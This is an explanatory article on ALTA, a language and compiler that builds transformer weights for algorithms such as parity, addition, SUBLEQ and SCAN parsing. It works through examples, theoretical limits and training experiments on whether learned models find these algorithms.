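# ALTA: a language and compiler for studying what transformers can represent and learn

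## How does ALTA turn a program into transformer weights?

ALTA, short for "A Language for Transformer Analysis", is a programming language for transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models. A programmer writes an algorithm in ALTA, and a compiler computes the weights of a transformer that carries it out, without any training. Shaw, Cohan and four colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind introduced the language in *ALTA* (2024) and released its code. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in February 2025.

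ALTA is meant to help explain why transformers often do badly on tasks that require combining known steps in new ways, for example when an input is longer than any in the training data. The architecture may be unable to represent the right procedure, or suitable weights may exist but training did not produce them. Test scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations. If an ALTA program compiles and the resulting transformer gives correct answers, then suitable weights exist, and the next place to look for the cause is training.

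The example throughout is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. It is easy to program, but transformers have long had trouble learning it.

### Transformers, RASP and Tracr

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words, characters or digits) and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position. Every layer has an attention sub-layer and an MLP sub-layer, and each reads from the residual stream and adds its result back.

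Attention moves information between positions. Each position computes a query and compares it with a key at every position. The softmax function turns the comparison scores into weights that sum to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the values at those positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to get the update. The intermediate numbers are the MLP's hidden units, and the number of hidden units is the MLP's width.

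Most transformers have different weights in every layer, but ALTA compiles programs to transformers whose layers all share the same attention and MLP weights. Running more layers repeats the same step, like a loop in ordinary code. If the number of layers can also depend on the input, the model is a Universal Transformer. In *Universal Transformers* (2018), Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues let each position halt at its own time and copied its state forward until all positions had halted or the model reached a maximum number of steps. According to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), many later versions dropped the halting, although interest in it revived in 2025 and 2026.

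The idea of programming a transformer is older than ALTA. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, so that a program can express only what a transformer's flow of information allows. RASP programs handle sequences as long as the input and square matrices of the same size. Operations on single entries, such as adding 1 to each, stand for the MLP. A pair of operations stands for attention:

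- `select` compares a sequence of keys with a sequence of queries and returns a matrix of true and false values, which marks the positions that each position draws on.
- `aggregate` averages a sequence over the marked positions.

With keys [0, 1, 2], queries [1, 2, 3] and the test "key is less than query", the matrix marks one position in its first row, two in the second and all three in the third. Aggregating [10, 20, 30] over this matrix averages the marked values in each row, which gives [10, 15, 20]. To reverse the word "hey", a program selects for each position the position equally far from the other end, then aggregates the letters.

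RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues mention the Universal Transformer as an exception in a footnote, and ALTA builds on it. RASP has also gained dialects since 2021. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses a restricted version to study which tasks transformers learn to extend to longer inputs, and *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates trained models into programs.

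*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. It has no input-dependent loops, and its MLPs act as lookup tables for functions of categorical values, which affects their size.

### The parts of an ALTA program

An ALTA program specifies variables, attention heads and an MLP function.

The variables describe the contents of the residual stream at each position. A categorical variable holds a whole number from a fixed range, a numerical variable holds a real number, and a set variable holds a set of whole numbers. Each variable's initial value depends on the token at that position, on the position's index, or on neither.

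Each attention head has query, key, value and output variables. Each position selects the positions whose key equals its query or, if the query is a set, belongs to it. Unlike RASP, ALTA doesn't let the programmer choose any other test for comparing keys and queries. This restricts programs little, because the MLP can write whatever query the next attention sub-layer needs, and set-valued queries can produce any pattern of selection. If the value variable is numerical, the output is the average over the selected positions. If it is categorical, averaging makes no sense, so each position must select exactly one position. If it selects none or several, the output is undefined, and the program stops with an error as soon as a later operation uses it.

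The MLP function updates the variables at each position. ALTA stores the function as a list of transition rules of the form "if these variables have these values, set this variable to that value". At most one rule may set a given variable at a time, and a variable that no rule sets keeps its value.

There are two ways to run the program. The interpreter works on the variables symbolically, with no neural network, which makes it useful for writing and debugging. The compiler produces weights. If I(P, x) is the interpreter's output for program P on input x, C(P) the compiled weights, and T(x, θ) the output of a transformer with weights θ, then the compiler aims at

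T(x, C(P)) ≈ I(P, x) for every input x.

The two sides agree up to the limits of numerical approximation. Both take a sequence of integers and return another of the same length.

A program may also contain a halting condition, which marks a position as finished when a chosen variable has a specified value. Without one, the user sets a maximum number of layers. The programmer decides when an ALTA program halts, whereas the Universal Transformer of 2018 learned when to halt.

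### A parity program, layer by layer

Shaw and colleagues wrote three programs for parity. The one they call Sequential (Absolute) passes a running result from left to right, one position per layer, and finds each position's neighbour by its absolute index, counted from 0. It has these variables:

| Variable | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| `parity` | running result | the input bit |
| `done` | whether the result is final | 1 at index 0, otherwise 0 |
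| `idx` | the position's own index | 0, 1, 2, … |
| `idx_left` | index of the left neighbour | 0, 0, 1, … |
| `parity_left` | the neighbour's `parity` | null |
| `done_left` | the neighbour's `done` | null |

Two attention heads fill the last two variables. Both use `idx_left` as the query and `idx` as the key, so each position selects its left neighbour, except the position at index 0, which has no left neighbour and selects itself. The MLP function needs one instruction, which applies when a position is not done but its left neighbour is. It replaces `parity` with the exclusive or of `parity_left` and `parity`, which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1, and sets `done` to 1. The halting condition is `done` = 1.

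On the input [1, 0, 1] the run goes as follows.

| | `parity` | `done` | `parity_left` | `done_left` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | null | null |
| Layer 1, after attention | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Layer 1, after MLP | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | null | null |
| Layer 2, after attention | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Layer 2, after MLP | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | null | null |

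In layer 1, only the middle position meets the condition. Its neighbour is done and has parity 1, and the middle position's own bit is 0, so the exclusive or is 1. The last position has to wait until layer 2, because its neighbour was not yet done when attention read it. In layer 2, the neighbour's parity is 1 and the last position's own bit is 1, so the result is 0. All positions are now done and the computation halts.

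The output [1, 1, 0] gives the parity of the input up to each position, and the final 0 is the parity of the whole string, which contains two ones. An input of length N takes N − 1 layers. Every layer performs the same step, so the program can run on a transformer that shares weights across layers.

### From variables to vectors

The compiler first gives every possible value of every categorical variable its own dimension of the residual stream. The dimension holds 1 if the variable has that value and 0 otherwise, which is called one-hot encoding. For example, `parity` = 1 becomes (0, 1), and `idx` = 2, with three positions, becomes (0, 0, 1). A null value is all zeros. For inputs of up to three tokens, the program needs 14 dimensions, two for each of the four two-valued variables and three for each index. A set variable can have several ones among its dimensions, and a numerical variable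 uses one dimension, which holds the number itself.

The starting values go into the embedding tables, which a transformer uses to convert tokens and positions into vectors. The token table supplies `parity`, the position table supplies `done`, `idx` and `idx_left`, and the model adds the two vectors. Because the position table needs a row for every index, the compiler needs the largest input length in advance. ALTA can also express attention to a relative position, such as "one to the left", so this limit is specific to the Sequential (Absolute) program.

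Next come the attention heads. Write zᵢ for the vector at position i. A head computes a score for every pair of positions,

lᵢⱼ = (W_Q zᵢ) · (W_K zⱼ),

turns the scores for position i into weights αᵢⱼ by softmax, and adds W_O Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W_V zⱼ to the residual stream. For the head that copies parity from the left, W_Q picks out the dimensions of `idx_left` and W_K picks out those of `idx`. W_V reads the two dimensions of `parity`, and W_O writes them into the two dimensions of `parity_left`. Nearly all other entries of these matrices are zero.

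In this program, each position must read only one neighbour, but softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. The compiler therefore multiplies the query and key entries by a scale factor λ, which is 100 by default. For example, the last position of [1, 0, 1] has `idx_left` = 1, so its query is (0, λ, 0). The three keys are (λ, 0, 0), (0, λ, 0) and (0, 0, λ), which give scores of 0, λ² = 10,000 and 0. Softmax raises e to the power of each score before it normalizes, so each unwanted position gets a weight of about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which rounds to zero in standard floating-point arithmetic. In practice the attention is binary, as in the interpreter.

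### From rules to an MLP

The MLP function of the parity program comes to seven transition rules.

| Rule | Conditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | `done` = 0, `done_left` = 1, `parity_left` = 1, `parity` = 0 | `parity` becomes 1 |
| R2 | `done` = 0, `done_left` = 1, `parity_left` = 1, `parity` = 1 | `parity` becomes 0 |
| R3 | `done` = 0, `done_left` = 1 | `done` becomes 1 |
| R4 | `parity_left` = 0 | `parity_left` becomes null |
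| R5 | `parity_left` = 1 | `parity_left` becomes null |
| R6 | `done_left` = 0 | `done_left` becomes null |
| R7 | `done_left` = 1 | `done_left` becomes null |

R1 to R3 implement the algorithm. The exclusive or needs no rule for a neighbour with parity 0, because `parity` then stays the same. R4 to R7 make the MLP clear the old contents of `parity_left` and `done_left` before the next layer writes there, because attention adds to the residual stream and cannot overwrite it.

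Each rule becomes one hidden unit. With z as the input vector, the MLP computes

h = σ(W₁z + b₁) and z′ = z + W₂h,

where σ(x) = max(0, min(1, x)). This function, a clipped ReLU, turns everything below 0 into 0 and everything above 1 into 1. The compiler fills in the weights as follows:

- In W₁, the row for a rule has a 1 in the dimension of each of its conditions and 0 elsewhere.
- In b₁, the entry for a rule with n conditions is 1 − n.
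- In W₂, the column for a rule has −1 in the dimension of the target variable's old value and +1 in that of its new value. If the new value is null, there is only the −1.

Together, W₁ and b₁ compute a logical "and". If all n conditions hold, the sum is n + (1 − n) = 1 and the unit is on. If any fail, the sum is 0 or less and the unit is off. W₂ then replaces the target's old value with the new one. Every rule's conditions must include the target's old value, because otherwise the compiler could not determine which dimension to reduce.

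For example, after attention in layer 2, the last position of [1, 0, 1] has `parity` = 1, `parity_left` = 1, `done` = 0 and `done_left` = 1.

R1 has four conditions, of which three hold, so its unit computes 3 − 3 = 0. All four of R2's conditions hold, so its unit computes 4 − 3 = 1. Both of R3's conditions hold, which gives 2 − 1 = 1. The clearing rules each have one condition and a bias of 0, so R5 and R7 give 1 while R4 and R6 give 0. The hidden units, in order, are (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1), and W₂ converts them into the following changes.

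| Variable | Input | Change | Output | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `parity` | (0, 1) | (+1, −1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| `parity_left` | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | null |
| `done` | (1, 0) | (−1, +1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| `done_left` | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | null |

The interpreter reached the same values. At the end, an output matrix picks out the two dimensions of `parity`, and the transformer returns the value with the larger entry.

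Programs with numerical or set variables need two additional MLP layers in front, which convert those variables to one-hot form so that rules can refer to them. The parity program does not need these layers because it has only categorical variables.

### Why sparse rules save width

A lookup table needs a row for every combination of values the function might receive, while a transition rule includes only the variables it depends on. Shaw and colleagues illustrate the difference with the task of deciding whether a string of N symbols from an alphabet of K is one of V known words. A full table has K^N rows, each of which needs a hidden unit, while the rules need only V units, one per word. For 1,000 five-letter words in a 26-letter alphabet, the rules need 1,000 units and the table needs 26⁵, or about 11.9 million.

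The difference is small in the parity program, which has seven rules compared with 16 combinations of the four variables they read, but it determines whether larger programs are feasible. The program for SCAN, a benchmark in which short commands become sequences of actions, has more than 10⁶⁰ possible variable combinations but compiles to fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

The saving depends on how the programmer writes the MLP function. If it is written as ordinary Python code, ALTA finds the rules by running the code on every possible assignment of values. For a large program, the compiler then has to handle the same explosion in combinations that the weights would otherwise have had to. The programmer can instead build the rules directly and state which variables each one depends on. All the widths that Shaw and colleagues report come from programs written this way.

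Some functions also have no sparse form. Suppose a single position held all N bits of a string in separate variables, and one MLP step had to compute their parity. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so every rule would have to include every bit, and the MLP would need a rule for each of the 2^(N−1) strings with an odd number of ones. The Sequential (Absolute) program needs only seven rules because it processes two bits at a time, but it uses more layers.

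### What the language leaves out

The ALTA compiler can produce only a small subset of the possible settings of a transformer's weights. Programs are deterministic, so they return one answer and cannot represent a probability distribution over answers, such as the one a language model produces for the next word. Support for arithmetic on real numbers is limited. Attention can average numbers, but before an MLP rule can use a number, the compiled model rounds it to the nearest value in a fixed list that the program specifies. A calculation over a wider range of numbers therefore needs a longer list and usually more rules.

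Compiled models also lack layer normalization, the step in standard transformers that rescales each vector to control its size. Shaw and colleagues left it out to simplify compilation, as Lindner and colleagues had done in Tracr. Shaw and colleagues analysed only encoder models, in which every position can attend to every other. ALTA would also work for decoder models, which generate text one token at a time, with a mask that hides later positions and an outer loop that appends each new token.

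A working ALTA program proves that some transformer can carry out the algorithm. Because of these gaps, though, if nobody manages to write a program for a task, a transformer that the compiler can't produce may still be able to do it.

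## What does ALTA show that transformers can compute?

A working ALTA program proves by construction that a transformer can carry out an algorithm, because it produces suitable weights. Researchers have often had to write the weight matrices for such proofs by hand. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang et al., 2026) collects many of these constructions, with code and tests.

With ALTA, a proof that a transformer can compute a function has two parts. First, the programmer must show that the algorithm gives the right answer on every input, by reasoning about it as they would about any other code. Second, the compiled model must behave like the program, which follows from how the compiler works, apart from numerical error and bugs. Tests can expose mistakes in either part, but only on the inputs tried.

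Shaw and colleagues wrote programs for parity, for adding whole numbers, for SUBLEQ (a computer with a single instruction) and for SCAN. Besides the Sequential (Absolute) program, they are:

| Program | Transition rules | Heads | Layers | Test of the compiled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Sequential (Relative) | 7 | 2 | one per bit | all correct, up to 40 bits |
| Parity, Sum + Modulo | grows with the number of ones | 1 | 1 | all correct, up to 40 bits |
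| Addition | 884 | 6 | N + 2 for N digits | all correct on sampled numbers of 1 to 50 digits |
| SUBLEQ | grows as N³ for N memory values | 5 | 3 per instruction | unit tests on simple programs |
| SCAN | under 2,000 | 13 | up to 512 | all correct on the whole dataset |

### Two more ways to compute parity

Sequential (Relative) doesn't use the position indices that limit the input length of Sequential (Absolute). Its input begins with a start token, which has parity 0 and starts out marked as done, and both attention heads always read the position one to the left. The seven rules stay the same. On [1, 0, 1], the first bit gets its final parity of 1 in layer 1, the second gets 1 in layer 2, and the third gets 0 in layer 3. Each position needs to store only four binary variables, regardless of input length.

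The Sum + Modulo program computes parity in a single layer by counting the ones. ALTA's attention can average but not add, so the program derives the count from an average. Its one head selects the start token and every 1 in the input, and averages a variable that is 1 at the start token and 0 elsewhere. With k ones, the result is 1/(k + 1). The MLP takes the reciprocal, subtracts 1 and finds the remainder after division by 2. For [1, 0, 1], the head selects three positions and returns 1/3. The MLP then gets a count of 3 − 1 = 2, so the parity is 0.

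However, the MLP has to grow with the maximum number of ones, because the fixed list of values to which ALTA rounds numbers must have an entry for every possible count. A version for up to 20 ones has 31 rules. The entries also get closer together as the count rises. For example, 20 ones give 1/21 and 21 ones give 1/22, which differ by only about 0.002.

No one-layer program can avoid this growth. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that no one-layer transformer with fixed weights computes parity at every length. The proof uses average sensitivity, the number of input bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all inputs of length n. For parity this number is n, because every flip changes the answer. In a one-layer transformer, attention can produce only ratios of linear functions of the bits, and a fixed MLP can do only a limited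 amount with them. The average sensitivity of the function it computes therefore grows no faster than √n times a power of log n.

Two layers are enough for a transformer to compute whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a transformer whose first layer computes k/n, where k is the number of ones and n is the length of the input, and uses it to mark position k. In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and another more to even ones, and the difference between their outputs shows whether k is odd or even. The model was fully accurate on strings of 1 to 1,000 bits.

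But the number that separates odd from even shrinks as the input grows. For even n, its size is 2 tanh(c)/n², where c is a constant the designer chooses. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.0000015, so longer inputs require more numerical precision. The construction also gives position i the code i/n, which depends on the length of the whole input. Kozachinskiy and colleagues removed that dependence with a four-layer construction that uses ordinary softmax attention. Sequential (Relative) works without special position codes or increasing precision, but it uses many more layers.

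### Why this does not contradict Hahn's limits

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves a well-known result that seems to rule out these programs. It first considers hard attention, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score. For any such transformer, Hahn shows how to fix a small share of the input bits so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the remaining bits. If the input is long enough, some of the remaining bits then have no effect on the output, even though flipping any one of them changes the parity.

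For softmax attention, the result is weaker. Flipping one bit of an n-bit input changes the vector from which the model computes its answer by at most a constant times 1/n. As the input grows, the model's confidence falls towards 50%, but its answer can still be correct. Chiang and Cholak's construction without layer normalization behaves this way.

Neither of Hahn's proofs applies to Sequential (Relative), because both require a fixed number of layers and its number of layers grows with the input length. Its attention is almost hard, since each head reads a single position. With L layers, information can travel only L positions to the right, so a version with a fixed number of layers would fail on long strings, as Hahn's theorem predicts. Hahn also noted that a transformer can make no mistakes up to any given maximum length if its layers, heads or parameter sizes can grow with that maximum.

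Later work found that depth can grow much more slowly than in ALTA's sequential programs. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studied regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize. Parity is one of the simplest, because the machine has to remember only one bit. The paper proved that for every regular language there is a transformer with fixed weights that recognizes it by repeating a block of eight layers about log₂ n times, where n is the input length, and then running nine final layers.

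A transformer can achieve logarithmic depth by combining partial results in pairs, then pairs of pairs, instead of from left to right. For 1,000 bits, this construction uses 89 layers, while ALTA's Sequential (Relative) program uses 1,000. For 20 bits, ALTA's program is shallower, with 20 layers against 49. The ALTA compiler could not produce the logarithmic-depth construction without changes, because the construction relies on layer normalization.

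Chiang and Cholak's two-layer transformer can compute parity, so parity does not need depth that grows with input length. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, some other regular-language tasks do need growing depth, such as tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements.

In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026), L repetitions are enough to detect connections in a graph across a distance of 3^L, so five repetitions reach 243 steps. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that r repetitions of a fixed block can compute no more than a logic circuit of polynomial size whose depth is proportional to r.

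### Adding 34 and 56

The addition program uses the method taught in schools, working from right to left and carrying. For 34 + 56, its input is START, 3, 4, +, 5, 6, END. The program tracks its progress with three pointers, each a variable that is 1 at one position and 0 at the others. They mark the current digit of the first number, the current digit of the second, and the place for the next digit of the answer.

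Two heads read the digits at the first two pointers and copy them to every position, so all positions compute the same sum and keep the same carry. The other four heads read the position one to the right. The program first uses them to find the last digit of each number. Later, each position uses them to take over a pointer from its right neighbour, which moves the pointer left.

| Layer | Tokens at the two number pointers | Carry before | What the MLP does |
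|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | 0 | places the pointers at 4 and 6, and the output pointer at 6 |
| 2 | 4 and 6 | 0 | computes 10, writes 0, carries 1, moves the pointers left |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | 1 | computes 9, writes 9, carries 0, moves the pointers left |
| 4 | START and + | 0 | detects START and switches to the last step |
| 5 | START and + | 0 | writes the final carry, 0, at the position of the + |

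The positions of the 5 and the 6 now hold the answer, 90. If the sum had three digits, the final carry would be its first digit. Shaw and colleagues give the number of layers as N + 2, where N is the number of digits in the larger number, but the code printed in their paper takes N + 3 because it uses a layer to detect START.

The 884 rules are enough for numbers of any length because digits and carries have a fixed range and the program uses no absolute positions. The tests could cover only a tiny fraction of the pairs of 50-digit numbers, so the evidence that the program works on the other pairs and on longer numbers is the reasoning behind the algorithm.

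### A computer with one instruction

SUBLEQ is short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". Its single instruction takes three memory addresses, A, B and C. It subtracts the value at A from the value at B and stores the result at B. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to the instruction at C, or halts if C is negative. Otherwise it continues with the next instruction. Suppose A holds 3 and B holds 5. Running the instruction once leaves 2 at B, so the program continues. Running it again leaves −1, so the program jumps. With unlimited memory, this instruction alone is enough to write any computer program.

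The ALTA program is an interpreter for SUBLEQ. Each input token is one memory register. The registers contain both the instructions and the data, so the same weights can run different SUBLEQ programs. Each instruction uses three layers. The first checks the addresses, the second subtracts and stores the result, and the third selects the next instruction.

Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) had already built a SUBLEQ interpreter by hand in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, with nine layers per instruction and two heads. Unlike ALTA's, their interpreter does not let a program modify its own instructions.

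But ALTA's interpreter is much wider. Its MLP width grows as N³, where N is the number of values a register can hold, while the earlier interpreter's grows as log N. For 100 values, N³ is a million and log₂ N is about 7. Giannou and colleagues also designed 13-layer looped transformers that invert matrices and train small neural networks by gradient descent. These would be hard to reproduce in ALTA because its arithmetic on real numbers is limited.

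This program has the weakest test evidence of all the programs. A compiled model also has a fixed range of memory values and a fixed number of registers, so it lacks the unlimited memory that a universal computer needs.

### Parsing SCAN commands

In SCAN, the command "jump twice" becomes the actions JUMP JUMP. Shaw and colleagues wrote a program that first works out the grammatical structure of the command with a shift-reduce parser. The parser keeps a stack of symbols. A shift moves the next word onto the stack. A reduce applies when the top of the stack matches a grammar rule, and replaces the matching symbols with a single symbol, NT, which stands for a phrase. For "jump twice" the steps are:

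| Action | Stack | Rules in the parse tree | Words left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | none | jump, twice |
| Shift | jump | none | twice |
| Reduce | NT | NT → jump | twice |
| Shift | NT, twice | NT → jump | none |
| Reduce | NT | NT → jump; NT → NT twice | none |

The program then walks through the tree to produce the output. The rule for "jump" gives JUMP, and the rule for "twice" repeats it.

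Transformers have no built-in stack, so the input includes extra "memory" tokens where the program stores the stack, the parse tree and the output. Pointers mark the top of the stack and the next word. At each parsing step, attention retrieves the top three stack symbols and the next word, and the MLP compares them with the grammar. Each rule therefore depends on only a few variables, which keeps the MLP small. Splitting the work into small steps takes as many as 512 layers, but Shaw and colleagues expect that more efficient programs exist.

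SCAN is finite, so the test could include every example, making it the most complete of the checks. The result shows that a transformer can apply the grammar to new combinations of words, but because the programmer supplied the grammar, the test doesn't establish whether a transformer could infer it from examples.

### What "length-invariant" means

Shaw and colleagues call their algorithms for parity and addition length-invariant. For Sequential (Relative) and the addition program, this means that one set of weights works for inputs of any length, although the number of layers still grows with the input. A standard transformer can use the same weights in every layer, but with 40 layers it could compute parity for at most 40 bits.

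In heads that match keys to queries, softmax gives unwanted positions tiny weights that add up as the input gets longer. In exact arithmetic, the selection would eventually fail, but only at lengths approaching e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The other programs are not length-invariant in this sense. Sum + Modulo needs more rules to handle inputs with more ones. SUBLEQ and SCAN use absolute positions, so the programmer must set the number of positions before compiling. Every SCAN input also needs enough memory tokens for its stack, tree and output.

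## Can training find the algorithms that ALTA shows are possible?

In Shaw and colleagues' parity and SCAN experiments, ordinary training never found an algorithm that worked beyond the training data, even in models large enough to represent one. Training on a program's intermediate values found one for parity, but it had to learn only part of the model.

### Parity from answers alone

Shaw and colleagues trained eight transformers end to end, using only inputs and final outputs, on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of up to 40. Each number of ones was about equally common in the data. The models differed in depth, weight sharing and position encoding. Relative encoding makes attention depend on the distance between two positions, and absolute encoding gives each position its own vector.

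All eight models were fully accurate on strings of up to 20 bits. On harder strings, where guessing gives about 50%, they did much worse:

| Layers | Weight sharing | Position encoding | Over 20 bits | Over 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | no | relative | 60% | 51% |
| 8 | yes | relative | 65% | 52% |
| 40 | no | relative | 55% | 51% |
| 40 | yes | relative | 54% | 48% |
| 8 | no | absolute | 49% | 50% |
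| 8 | yes | absolute | 50% | 52% |
| 40 | no | absolute | 50% | 51% |
| 40 | yes | absolute | 52% | 51% |

The eight-layer models could not have learned the sequential algorithm for all the training strings, because it needs about one layer per bit. The 40-layer models with shared weights, especially the one with relative encoding, are the fair test of whether training can find this algorithm. The Sequential (Relative) program compiles to a model of this kind that is correct on every test string, but the trained model reached only 54% accuracy on the longer test strings.

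The models with relative encoding had some success on longer strings, but only when the number of ones had occurred in training. Slightly above 20 ones, each model began to give the same answer for every string. A constant answer is right for every other count, so accuracy alternated between 0 and 100% as the number of ones rose.

### SCAN from answers alone

Shaw and colleagues used four difficult splits of the SCAN data into training and test sets. In one, the test examples are longer than the training examples. The other three, called maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits, have similar words in both sets but combine them very differently.

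The best test accuracy on any split was 13%. Models with weight sharing had up to 256 encoder layers and 256 decoder layers, for a total of 512, the number the ALTA program may need. The extra depth did not help, and on the length split, accuracy with weight sharing and relative encoding fell from 11% with two layers each in the encoder and decoder to 5% with 256 in each.

Even the two-layer models fitted the training data, so a shallow solution can fit the training examples and still fail on the test examples. The trained models were encoder-decoders, in which one stack of layers reads the command and another writes the actions, whereas the compiled program runs on an encoder alone, with memory tokens. The experiment therefore shows that depth did not help a common architecture, but it did not test whether training could find the program in the architecture ALTA compiles it for.

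### Training on intermediate values

Trace supervision gives the model much more information. Shaw and colleagues ran each parity program on the training strings and recorded the variables at every position, before and after each MLP sub-layer. They then trained an MLP to turn the "before" vectors into the "after" vectors. The compiler supplied all the other weights, including those for attention.

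| Test strings | Sequential (Relative) | Sequential (Absolute) | Sum + Modulo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Over 20 bits | 100% | 52% | 78% |
| Over 20 ones | 100% | 51% | 50% |

The MLP's inputs help explain why Sequential (Relative) succeeds. Its MLP takes four binary variables as input, and strings of up to 20 bits produce every combination that longer strings can. A 40-bit string requires more steps but produces no new combinations. In Sum + Modulo, by contrast, a string with 21 ones gives the MLP a count that never occurred in training. In Sequential (Absolute), longer strings introduce new position indices.

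The training settings also differed between programs. Sequential (Relative) used an MLP with two layers of 128 units, while the other two programs used four layers of 4,096 units and a different optimizer. Sum + Modulo trained for 400,000 steps instead of 50,000, and its training version stored the count as a categorical variable because the MLP learned more easily from that format. These differences prevent a controlled comparison of how hard the programs are to learn, but the failures occur where the training data leave something unspecified.

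The MLP in this experiment also did not have to learn which variables to keep, how to encode them or which positions to attend to, as a model trained end to end would. For future work, Shaw and colleagues suggest a looser form of trace supervision that would let the model learn its own encoding, provided a simple linear classifier could recover the variables from the residual stream.

### Predicting the failures without training

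Shaw and colleagues also developed a way to predict these results from the program and the training data. They call a rule set minimal if removing any rule or any condition of a rule would change the MLP's output on at least one input that arises when the program runs on the training data.

The ALTA paper makes the minimal version of a program by removing every rule the program never used on the training data and replacing the starting values for unseen tokens and positions with defaults. If the minimal version still works on the test data, the training data specify everything the test requires.

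For training strings of up to 20 bits, the three parity programs give different results:

- **Sequential (Relative)** loses nothing. The strings 10 and 11 are enough to use all seven rules, so the minimal version works at every length.
- **Sequential (Absolute)** keeps its rules but loses the starting values for later positions, so it fails on longer strings.
- **Sum + Modulo** loses the rules for more than 20 ones. It still works on longer strings with 20 ones or fewer.

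Trace supervision produced the same pattern. Minimal versions of the other programs also generalize well. The addition program needs only examples with up to three digits to work at any length, and the SCAN program solves the length and MCD test sets perfectly. However, end-to-end training on SCAN reached at most 13% accuracy. Minimality can therefore show whether the data determine the rest of a given program, but not whether ordinary training will find that program.

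### The link to RASP

This approach builds on the RASP-Generalization Conjecture from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, which concerns transformers that generate one token at a time. According to the conjecture, such a model is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- The solution is simple enough to write in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP in which programs can compare positions or step to the next or previous one, but cannot do other arithmetic with them.
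- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter RASP-L program that fits them but fails elsewhere.

In the paper's experiments, models generalized well on tasks with short RASP-L programs, such as counting and sorting. Parity has no known short RASP-L program, and models did no better than chance on strings five or more tokens longer than those in training.

Parity became much easier when the model could write down its intermediate results. For the bits 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, labelled a to e, the model writes "+ c - d +". A plus sign means that the number of 1s so far is even, and the sign flips after the label of each 1. Each new token requires only one step of the algorithm. Most models trained on lengths above 35 solved strings of length 50 perfectly.

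RASP-L excludes arithmetic on positions, and the RASP-L paper also rejected the sum-and-modulo solution to parity, partly on intuitive grounds. Minimality gives a more explicit reason for both choices. A finite training set never contains every position or every count, so it leaves parts of these programs unspecified.

### Two theorems about minimal rules

Two theorems connect minimality to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Write θ̂ for the compiled MLP weights, zₙ for the MLP inputs that arise from the training data, and f for the MLP's output. The loss is

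L(θ) = Σₙ ‖f(θ, zₙ) − f(θ̂, zₙ)‖₁ + α‖θ‖₁.

The first term adds up the absolute errors in the output, and the second penalizes large weights. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty.

The theorems concern whether the compiled weights are a strict coordinate-wise local minimum, a point where any small change to a single weight, up or down, raises the loss.

- **Theorem 1:** if the rule set is not minimal, the compiled weights are not such a minimum.
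- **Theorem 2:** if the rule set is minimal and α is below 1, they are.

The theorems cover only the MLP and only programs with categorical variables, and they leave out the rules that clear attention outputs. They also cover changes to only one weight at a time, so they don't rule out a better solution nearby that requires changing several weights together. Even where the compiled weights are a minimum, training may never reach them.

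### A gap in Theorem 1

The published proof of Theorem 1 works for unused rules. If a rule never applies, its output weights have no effect on the error, and shrinking them lowers the penalty. The proof then applies the same argument to redundant conditions, where it fails, as a small example shows.

If the training inputs (a, b) are (0, 1) and (1, 1), the rule "if a = 0 and b = 1, set a to 1" has a redundant condition, b = 1, because b is always 1. The rule set is therefore not minimal. The compiled hidden unit has a weight of 1 for each condition and a bias of −1, so it is 1 on the first input and 0 on the second. Its two non-zero output weights are −1 and +1.

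Now change one weight at a time by a small amount ε:

| Change | Added error | Change in penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the weight for b = 1 | 2ε, on the first input | −αε |
| Raise the weight for b = 1 | 2ε, on the second input | +αε |
| Lower the weight for a = 0 | 2ε, on the first input | −αε |
| Raise the weight for a = 0 | none | +αε |
| Raise the bias towards 0 | 2ε, on the second input | −αε |
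| Lower the bias | 2ε, on the first input | +αε |
| Move a non-zero output weight towards 0 | ε, on the first input | −αε |
| Move a non-zero output weight away from 0 | ε, on the first input | +αε |
| Change any weight that is 0 | none or more | +αε |

If α is below 1, the total loss is higher in every row. The compiled weights are therefore a strict coordinate-wise local minimum, which contradicts the theorem. The proof assumes that the weight for a redundant condition does not affect the error, but it does, because the bias is still set for two conditions.

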